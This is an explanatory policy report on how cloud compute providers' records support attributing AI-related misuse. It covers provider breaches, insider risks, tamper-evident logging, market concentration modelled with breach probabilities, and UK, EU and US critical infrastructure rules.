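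While the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed a second intrusion. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had entered the email accounts of senior Microsoft executives in November 2023. The group used what it found there to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported in March that Microsoft was still trying to remove the group from its systems, and that the group was trying to break into customers' networks with stolen access data.

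Microsoft said that Midnight Blizzard first searched the mailboxes for information about itself. This directly threatens attribution, because an intruder who reads the investigators' files can learn which habits gave him away and change them. Investigators who use records of a group's past behavior to link it to a state therefore have to keep the group from reading those records.

The intrusion did less damage to the provider's records than a stolen signing key. As far as Microsoft has disclosed, the group used passwords and keys it found, some in emails between Microsoft and its customers, and did not forge identities. Investigators could therefore look for the affected credentials one by one.

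### Breaking through from the next account

An attacker can also start as an ordinary customer. Providers often run several customers' jobs on the same machine and rely on tenant isolation to keep each customer's workloads and data separate. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a serious flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that lets isolated jobs use GPUs. A customer's job could break out of its isolation and take control of the host machine, including any other customers' data there. Nvidia fixed the flaw, but in 2025 Wiz reported another with much the same effect. Each time, Wiz estimated that more than a third of cloud environments ran the affected software.

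Researchers found both flaws, and neither announcement reported criminal use. In September 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in Azure AI Foundry, its service for building products on AI models. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026), nobody had observed anyone exploiting it.

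A breakout of this kind harms attribution less than an intrusion into the control plane. Suppose a neighbour uses the design firm's slice of a machine to attack someone. The first records will lead to the firm, but the central logs should still show which customers had jobs on that machine. If there were eight, the investigator has eight suspects instead of all the provider's customers. Many providers also put a stronger barrier around each customer, so a flaw in one layer may not be enough for a breakout. A company that rents whole machines for a large training run has no neighbours on them.

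### The intrusions of autumn 2026

In November 2026, Reuters reported that intruders had reached the control plane of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. One source compared this access to a universal remote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports*). Staff had discovered the intrusion during an upgrade in the previous month or so. Reuters could not establish who was responsible, how far they got or whether they took anything.

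The breach still disrupted users, because the Air Force stopped moving applications onto the platform and staff could not install security fixes on those already there. The Associated Press's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that the breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems.

A contractor runs Cloud One on top of services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Those companies keep their own logs, which the intruders may not have reached and which could help investigators reconstruct events. But the companies' customer is the Air Force, so if the intruders ran jobs through Cloud One, the logs would probably attribute those jobs to the Air Force.

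#### Secrets that open other doors

Another intrusion that month shows how a weakness at a provider can lead to account thefts elsewhere. Companies use Azure API Management, a Microsoft service, to connect their programs, and it stores the keys and passwords those programs need. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026) quotes an advisory in which Microsoft admits that outsiders could have read customers' stored secrets before it identified the problem on 18 November. Microsoft closed the access path the next day but did not disclose how many customers were affected.

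A customer again played a large part in the discovery. *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and helped to identify the flaw. Equinor contained the attack that Friday. Its oil and gas production continued, and it found no sign of data theft. The attacker remains unidentified.

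Anyone who copied a secret from this service could use it directly on whatever it protected until the owner replaced it. If the secret gave access to a model hosted by another company, nothing in that company's logs would lead back to Azure. Microsoft said the exposure arose where customers had not followed its documented security advice, so some of them may also face a dispute over who was at fault.

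The same month, intruders accessed customers' administrator email addresses and account set-up details through Microsoft's identity service. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, warns that this makes it easier to create convincing fake messages. That exposure is much less serious than the loss of a signing key.

#### An AI provider and its supplier

Fireworks, a California company that hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group first stole billing information and customers' secrets. Later that month, intruders attacked another cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. They used that attack to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which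 exposed more customer data.

This workload did not belong to any Fireworks customer. The supplier presumably had the machines registered to Fireworks, so an investigator who started from the supplier's billing records would have reached a victim. Victims further down the chain included Notion, a software company that had used Fireworks to run models inside its product. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, and four days later Fireworks told it that the intruders might have accessed customer data.

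Secrets stolen from AI companies can be worth a lot of money. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who saw thieves run up more than $100,000 of charges for hosted models in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. That daily figure is more than twice Sysdig's 2024 worst-case estimate of $46,000. In early November, three more companies that supply tools to software developers, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed hacks. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connects these hacks with the theft of AI access tokens and the use of AI in attacks.

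#### Does the old judgement hold?

The attacks by Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard are consistent with Heim and colleagues' judgement that ordinary cloud security does not stop expert state-backed groups. When Anthropic tightened the protection of its most capable models in May 2025, it similarly acknowledged that the new measures were meant to stop most criminals but not sophisticated state attackers.

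The more reassuring half of the judgement, that careful customers are probably safe from opportunists, now looks weaker. Criminals seeking money got into Fireworks without a state's resources. But they were an experienced group, not opportunists trying stolen passwords at random, and a smaller provider like Fireworks may have weaker defences than the largest clouds. We can't use the intrusions at Cloud One and Azure API Management to settle the question until someone identifies the attackers.

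### Misuse from inside

A provider's engineers don't have to break in, because their work requires them to create accounts, access machines and read logs. If one of them runs a job under a customer's name, the provider's records will be wrong in the same way as after an intrusion, but there will be no intrusion to find.

An employee can make even carefully kept records misleading. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working for Chinese start-ups, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in California, so the entrance log recorded a real badge scan even though Ding was not there.

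Contractors can also make tracing harder. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems. An American "digital escort" with the right clearance entered their commands, often without the expertise to judge what the commands did. Microsoft ended the practice for Defense Department work after the report. ProPublica did not find that anyone had abused the practice, but a log of those sessions could have identified the escort and not the engineer who wrote the command.

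Some providers also develop their own AI. Heim and colleagues list Google, Meta, ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies whose large data centres support the most advanced AI research. When a company trains a model on its own machines, there is no outside account holder, no passport to check and perhaps no bill. The middle two links then lead to an internal team, and the last link requires finding out who in the company knew about the job and approved it.

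In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern whom it accused of deliberately disrupting the training of one of its AI models, and later sued him. ByteDance was the victim, but it also ran the machines and kept the evidence, so if its executives had been accused instead, outsiders would have had little reason to accept its logs as proof. A company could at least register every large internal job to a named team and manager, as it would a customer's job. An inspector would then have someone to question, but would still need evidence that the company can't edit.

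### Records that an intruder cannot rewrite

The most useful protection for attribution is a record that the intruder can't reach. A provider could send a copy of its logs to an independent party as it writes them. An intruder who later took over the provider could not change the entries already copied. But the copy would contain much private information about customers, and CDT's warning about records that attract hackers also applies to it.

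A provider can avoid most of this by sending digital fingerprints instead of the logs. It calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is the standard function that turns text into a fingerprint. Suppose the independent party receives the latest fingerprint every minute. If someone then alters an entry from 3 March, its fingerprint and all later ones change and no longer match the independent party's copies. The independent party can prove that someone changed the log without learning anything about the customers, but it can't restore the original.

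Fingerprints do not help when a log entry is false from the start. Storm-0558 did not have to rewrite the mailbox log, because its access looked authorised there. CISA reproduced the group's actions and found that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers record every token they issue and check that record whenever someone presents a token. With that check, the email service would have rejected Storm-0558's tokens, because there was no record of issuing them. Google already did this as far as possible. The method does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's login system, and an intruder who controls the issuing system can create the record as well. An independent copy of the record would at least keep the intruder's tokens visible. Browser makers adopted a comparable arrangement after DigiNotar's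 collapse. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs run by different organisations.

The Board also wanted providers to give customers free logs of access to their data, including access by the provider's own staff, and to keep those logs for at least six months. This would give many customers a chance to notice what the provider misses, as the State Department did. Small firms will rarely have anyone to read the logs, so providers would need to supply alerts too. The Board recommended keeping records of access to signing keys for as long as each key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had a much better chance of finding out how it lost the 2016 key.

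### Protecting the keys and limiting the staff

A hardware security module stores a secret key and signs data with it without releasing the key. An intruder therefore can't copy the key and use it later from elsewhere, but can still misuse it while controlling a system that is allowed to request signatures. The module can count the signatures it makes. If it signed 10,004,000 tokens in a day and the provider's records show only 10,000,000, the provider should investigate the other 4,000.

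Replacing keys often limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, as it does with customers' credentials. The key Storm-0558 used was seven years old. If each customer has a separate key, a thief who takes one can impersonate only that customer. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that at least one major provider already used each of the main protections it recommended, which makes it hard to argue that they are impractical.

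Access rules for staff work on the same principle. An engineer can get access to one customer's machine for two hours, after a colleague approves the reason, instead of permanent access to everything. The approval is also evidence because it names two people. These rules slow down repairs during an outage, so providers will want a way to bypass them in an emergency. That bypass needs the closest scrutiny because a dishonest employee will also try to use it.

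### How strong an attacker to plan for

The research organisation RAND has proposed a way to decide how much protection is enough. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) concerns the theft of model weights. Such a theft matters for attribution because a thief can run the model on his own machines, where no provider has an account to trace. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

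| Level | Attackers | RAND's rough picture of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
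| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's measures for the higher security levels include keeping fewer copies of the model weights, restricting who can access them, running programmes against insider threats and using confidential computing. RAND expected that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

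The levels describe how well weights are protected, but a provider could also apply them to its control plane. The group that robbed Fireworks probably belongs around level 3, and Storm-0558 at level 4 or above. A provider secured to level 3 might therefore have reliable records for ordinary fraud and most theft of computing, because few fraudsters could corrupt them. Those records would deserve much less trust if a foreign intelligence service had a reason to frame someone. Before a government imposes sanctions based on a provider's logs, it should ask which level protected them and whether any outside evidence supports them.

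## Whether concentration makes misuse easier or harder to contain

A large compute provider can pay for stronger defences than a small one, but an intruder who gets past them reaches more customers. Writers on cloud computing have argued since at least 2009 about which matters more.

### Who holds the market

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. About 61% of it went to three American companies. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, takes these shares from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm:

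| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Outside the top ten | 3% |

Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce each have 2% of the market. The combined share of the three largest companies had risen slowly from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. It now seems to have fallen, though rounding makes the size of the drop uncertain.

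AI services bring in only about a third of cloud revenue, according to Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), so these shares are a rough guide to AI computing. Better figures exist for chip ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, mainly in chips it designed.

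However, companies that own AI chips don't necessarily rent them out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Meta has no cloud business, and Google divides its chips between its own AI work and its customers. The five companies' share of rented AI computing could therefore be well above or below 71%.

A few customers also use a great deal of the rented computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies rented nearly all of this computing from a handful of cloud providers.

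Smaller firms that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds, are growing quickly. The research firm Gartner expects them to take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*). But they are spending far more cash than they take in (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). Synergy's chief analyst expects mergers or takeovers among neoclouds, so there may be fewer small providers even if their combined share rises.

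### The case for a few large providers

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues gave spam filtering as an example of how centralisation can help defenders. Gmail has so many users that Google sees an enormous amount of spam, which it can use to train a better filter for all of them.

A large provider has the same advantage in spotting abuse. If the reseller in the earlier example had opened all 3,000 accounts at one provider, that provider could have spotted the shared payment cards without negotiating with competitors about customer data.

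With few providers, a government also has few checkpoints to supervise. Heim and colleagues want providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. Small firms will find it hard to pay for all this. A security team that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.01% of AWS's sales at their current rate, but 40% of sales at a rental firm that brings in $50 million.

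Size also makes it easier for a provider to refuse a customer. AWS would lose revenue if it suspended a large AI company, but it would survive. A provider that depends on one customer for much of its income has a strong reason not to suspend that customer on suspicion. Gibson reports that in 2026 Anthropic committed about $35 billion to the neocloud Lambda and $45 billion to another, Nscale.

Money does not guarantee good security. Microsoft could easily have afforded to replace the seven-year-old signing key that Storm-0558 used. A smaller provider might have made the same mistake, but it could not have exposed nearly as many organisations.

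### The case against them

Marinos and Briscoe (2009) made an early version of this argument in *Community Cloud Computing*, under the heading "Failure of Monocultures". When a cloud fails, so does every organisation that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Their example was an outage of Amazon's storage service that disabled several other businesses. They accepted that a large cloud usually fails less often than a company's own servers, but thought the internet as a whole was becoming less resilient.

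A proposed community cloud would run on the spare capacity of its members' personal computers, with no company in control. Its designers expected it to survive failures because the computers would be so varied. But all the computers would need to run the same sharing software, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

A community cloud would also have no provider that keeps customer records and can shut off service. Marinos and Briscoe wanted each user to have one identity for all services, which might help an investigator, but someone would still have to check that the identity was real.

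They also objected to the provider's control over its customers. They warned that a cloud company may profit from renting machines to a start-up while wanting to keep its dominance over that start-up's market. This conflict is now common in AI. SpaceX, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, and competes with both in AI models. If SpaceX suspended Anthropic for alleged misuse, outsiders would have good reason to question its motives.

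A provider that can cut off a criminal can also cut off an unpopular customer or a rival, and this power is greater when the customer has no other provider to turn to. In January 2021 AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month before it found other hosts.

By contrast, an Israeli military intelligence unit seems to have had an alternative to Microsoft's cloud in 2025. The Guardian reported that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data and was planning to put it on AWS.

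People will disagree about whether either customer deserved to be cut off. Having more providers protects customers from one company's mistakes or bias, but it also protects customers guilty of serious misuse.

### A model of breaches

A small calculation can show what worries each side. Suppose one market has ten providers, each serving 10% of customers. Each has a 2% chance per year of a full breach, in which an intruder takes over the provider's control plane and can reach all its customers. Another market has two providers, each serving half the customers. They have better security, so each has a 1% chance per year of a full breach. In both markets, a breach at one provider does not change the chance of a breach at another.

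The expected share of customers exposed is each provider's share of customers multiplied by its chance of a breach, added up over all providers:

ten providers: 10 × 10% × 2% = 2%

two providers: 2 × 50% × 1% = 1%

The two large providers are better on average. But a breach at either one exposes half or more of the customers, while with the ten small providers, that many are exposed only if at least five have a breach in the same year.

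five or more of ten: C(10,5) × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵ + … ≈ 0.0000007

at least one of two: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

C(10,5), the number of ways to choose five providers from ten, is 252. The dots stand for the even rarer cases of six or more.

| In one year | Ten providers | Two providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of customers exposed | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one full breach | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that half or more of customers are exposed | Under one in a million | 2% |

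The ten small providers have a breach about once every five or six years, and the two large ones about once every 50 years. Frequent small breaches are easier to manage for attribution. When one of ten providers can't trust its logs, investigators can still use sound records from the other nine to follow an intruder who also rented machines from them. If there are only two providers and one can't trust its logs, every case that depends on its half of the market's records is in doubt.

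The real market is less extreme than either example. No provider has half of it, and three breaches would expose half of cloud spending only if they hit AWS, Microsoft and Google. If each had an independent 1% chance of being breached each year, all three would be breached in the same year about once in a million years. A breach of AWS alone would still expose a quarter of the market.

This comparison depends on invented probabilities. Nobody has shown that large providers are twice as secure as small ones, and a large provider attracts attackers who wouldn't bother with a small one. If the extra attention raised a large provider's yearly chance of a breach to 2%, the expected exposure would be the same in both markets, but the market with two large providers would still have the higher risk of a catastrophe.

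### When providers fail together

Breaches at different companies may not be independent if the companies use the same chips and software. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing. The flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let jobs escape their containers therefore affected many providers at once.

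Providers also rent from one another. Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. A customer that leaves a neocloud for Azure to reduce its risk could therefore end up back on the neocloud's machines. If those machines are misused, the neocloud can trace the job to Microsoft, but only Microsoft can trace it to the customer.

The model can include such shared causes. Let *f* be the part of each provider's risk that comes from a cause which breaches every provider together, and keep each provider's total risk at 2% or 1% as before. The chance that half or more of the customers are exposed is then approximately:

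ten providers: 2% × *f*

two providers: 2% − 1% × *f*

| Part of the risk that is shared (*f*) | Ten providers | Two providers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 0.0001% | 2.0% |
| A quarter | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Half | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Two thirds | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If a quarter of the risk is shared, the chance of a catastrophe with ten providers is thousands of times what it would be if none were shared. If more than two thirds is shared, ten providers are worse than two by every measure in the model, because they have weaker security and still fail together. The real value of *f*, the shared fraction, is unknown. A regulator could learn more about it by asking providers which suppliers and management software they have in common than by counting the providers.

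The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 is a clear example of a shared failure. By Microsoft's estimate, it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The update also crashed Windows machines that customers rented on several large clouds. Splitting the cloud market among more companies would not have helped customers who ran CrowdStrike's software on every cloud they used.

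Location can be a shared cause too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Competing companies in the same country can be subject to the same court orders and depend on the same electricity grid. This concentration helps contain misuse in some ways, since one government can set rules for most of the machines.

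### Losing service and losing control

The largest recent cloud failures have been outages. An outage stops customers from using the machines, but it doesn't give an intruder control of them, and the surviving logs are still genuine. In a breach, an intruder gains some control over the machines or the data, perhaps without interrupting service. Outages show how many people depend on a provider, but they can't be used to estimate how often intruders will get in.

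On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Amazon said that automated programs that update address records got out of sync and left one record empty. Other systems then could not find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports.

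Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. The outage lasted more than eight hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox and Alaska Airlines, among others.

The first outage could have made misuse harder to stop, although neither outage involved an intruder. AWS warned at the time that customers might have trouble changing users' permissions, so a customer who discovered a stolen key that morning might have been unable to cancel it. A provider should keep the tools for cancelling credentials working even when much of its other software has failed.

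#### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Businesses with no connection to the war lost service because they shared a provider with the American armed forces.

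AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres with separate buildings and power, so that one zone can take over from another. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but a drone attack can easily cover it. The strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service.

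Accounts of the disruption differ. Two days after the strikes, Chan described it as localised and limited compared with AWS's earlier software failures. Six weeks later, Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, described regional and global disruption and wrote that the usual backup arrangements had failed because several sites were damaged at once.

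Later news supports Christian's account of how severe the damage in the Gulf was. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies they could still reach. Any logs stored only in the lost zone are presumably gone too, so even a purely physical attack can end an investigation.

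These events are better evidence for spreading machines geographically than for having many companies. A single provider with data centres on several continents can survive a strike that would put a small firm with one building out of business. The October 2025 outages are better evidence against relying on one company, because a software fault in one region had effects far outside it.

There is much less evidence about loss of control. The attack by Storm-0558 comes closest to the model's full breach, and the Azure API Management flaw is a lesser case. Two cases at one large provider are too few to show whether large providers suffer serious breaches more or less often than small ones.

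### Whether the duties favour large firms

Rules that make providers check and monitor their customers could increase concentration. Much of the cost is in setting up the system, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained, and a large firm can spread that cost over many more customers. A large firm also has more past cases of abuse to build its monitoring software from.

Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can increase concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year.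 But changing cloud providers is much harder than removing tracking software from a website, so the effect on compute providers could be slower and last longer.

A duty can favor small or large providers, depending on how officials design it. A provider with fewer than about 760 H100s cannot exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule by renting them out, so that rule gives the smallest firms a slight advantage. A duty to verify everyone who rents a server would instead favor larger firms. But if small providers are exempt, people who fail the checks at large providers will look for the exempt ones.

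Small firms can also buy identity checks from a specialist instead of building their own system. This makes the checks much cheaper, but if ten providers use the same specialist, an intruder there could steal passport scans from the customers of all ten. In a similar case, the messaging service Discord said in October 2025 that an attack on a customer service supplier might have exposed identity photos from about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to prove their age.

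The concern about driving out small providers, which give customers an alternative to the big three, is most serious for general identity checks. If officials want those checks for other reasons, they could let small providers start with the cheapest ones and add more as they grow.

### Using several clouds

A customer can reduce its dependence on one provider by using two. How well this works depends on how it divides the work.

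A hospital that keeps its appointment system ready to run on both AWS and Azure loses service only if both are down at the same time. If outages of 15 hours and eight hours, like those of October 2025, fell at random within a year, the chance that they would overlap at all would be about 0.3%. But many companies that use two clouds run the application on one and the login system on the other. A hospital that did this would have lost service in both outages, instead of only one if it had used a single provider.

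A second provider raises the risk of theft, however. If the hospital keeps a full copy of its patient records with each provider, an intruder needs to get into only one. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the yearly chance that the records are stolen rises from 1% to nearly 2%. The hospital also has twice as many credentials to protect and two sets of security settings to get right. It could encrypt the second copy and keep the key elsewhere, which would reduce the risk considerably but make switching to that copy slower.

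Switching cloud providers is harder for a company that needs hundreds of GPUs for AI, because it cannot assume that a second provider will have them free when the first one fails. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. Switching may be easier for a company that only queries a hosted model, because the big clouds all offer models from several developers. The company still needs to check that the second cloud does not send its queries to the same machines as the first.

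For most small companies, a single provider with a backup in a distant region is probably the best choice. This would have got them through the strikes in the Gulf, and it leaves them only one set of credentials to secure. An intruder in the provider's control plane could delete the backup too, so a second copy outside the provider is worth having for any data they could not do without. Running everything on two clouds makes sense for organisations that can pay for spare capacity and regularly practise switching between them.

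Using several clouds also makes misuse harder to trace. Suppose an intruder breaks into the hospital's account at one provider, finds a key for a hosted model at another, and uses it from the hospital's own rented machines. The second provider sees a valid key used from a familiar address, while the first sees ordinary encrypted traffic leaving a customer's machine. Only the hospital is entitled to both sets of logs, so it should collect them in one place before any intrusion and make sure neither account can delete them.

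## What critical infrastructure policy should require

A hospital can protect its own logs, but it can't inspect its provider's control plane. A government can order such an inspection if the law treats the provider as critical infrastructure, a system whose failure would seriously harm the country and whose operator may therefore have special duties. Britain, the European Union and the United States have all moved toward such laws. Their laws are mainly meant to keep services running, so most of their benefit for attribution is a side effect.

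### Britain

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside power stations and water supplies. This gave operators closer support from officials in an emergency but added no legal duties. Cloud companies already had some duties under 2018 regulations, which require them to report an incident within 72 hours if it substantially affects their service. An intruder who forges identities without disrupting the service may not trigger that duty.

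The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. Companies would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, even if nothing had stopped working, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would then have to identify and tell the customers the incident had probably harmed. The Bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

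The Bill deals separately with cloud services and the buildings that house them. It covers a data centre whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the building only for itself. An H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1 megawatt supports about 770 chips, and an AI company could run more than 7,000 in its own building without coming under the data centre rules. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that smaller sites could still come partly within the Bill if they supplied essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

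The Bill covers GPU rental because it is a cloud service, but whether it covers hosted models is less clear. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one definition to find out whether the Bill already included language models and chatbots, according to her note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, but left the details to later regulations.

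Finance already has a separate regime. On 13 July 2026 three financial regulators began overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many banks at once. In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor.

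The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits the oversight to the resilience of services to British financial firms, so it doesn't cover a criminal's use of rented GPUs. But a provider often uses the same identity system for banks and its other customers, so all of them benefit if regulators make it improve that system. The regulators can demand information, publicly censure a supplier and, as a last resort, ban it from serving financial firms, but they can't fine it. A ban on AWS would probably hurt British banks more than most incidents that might prompt it, so AWS has little reason to fear one.

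### The European Union

The EU's main network security law, the NIS2 directive, covers cloud companies and data centres whoever their customers are. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and assets both above €10 million, so it covers medium-sized GPU rental firms.

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Authorities can inspect large providers routinely but normally need signs of a problem before inspecting medium-sized ones. Fines for large providers can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and member states may set a higher maximum.

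The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers only finance. In November 2025, EU regulators used it to name 19 critical technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). The regulators can supervise these suppliers directly and inspect their premises, even outside the EU. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, they can charge it 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months, which is at most half a per cent of a year's turnover. They cannot fine a supplier for ignoring their recommendations, but national authorities can make banks stop using it.

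In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a third law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to govern which clouds public bodies may use. It sets four levels of protection against foreign control, and public bodies would need a higher level for more sensitive work. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal includes AI systems that a company hosts remotely, so it is clearer on hosted models than the British Bill. At the lowest level, a provider would assess itself on matters such as whether its machines and customer data are in the EU. The proposal was still going through the EU's legislative process in November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

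### The United States

The American government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors and places cloud computing in the one for information technology. Companies in a sector receive advice and shared warnings, but have no general duty to meet a security standard. Finance is again an exception, because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine the companies that run computer services for banks.

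The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA must first issue a final rule, and it has missed the legal deadline. On 10 November 2026 the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). CISA's 2024 draft covered most large companies in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA could subpoena a company that ignored its questions and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court, but it could not audit companies routinely.

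The United States has also lost its best means of learning from attacks on providers, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Without the Board's questions, Microsoft might never have corrected its account of how it lost the 2016 signing key. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member in January 2025, while the Board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and does not appear to have appointed replacements.

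The November export rule is the American measure of 2026 that affects AI data centres most directly. It requires them to identify their customers, but does not set a general standard for protecting the control plane. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for new standards for highly secure AI data centres, but for military and intelligence use.

| Regime | Who is covered | Deadline for reports | Audit powers | Penalties | AI computing |
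|---|---|---|---|---|---|
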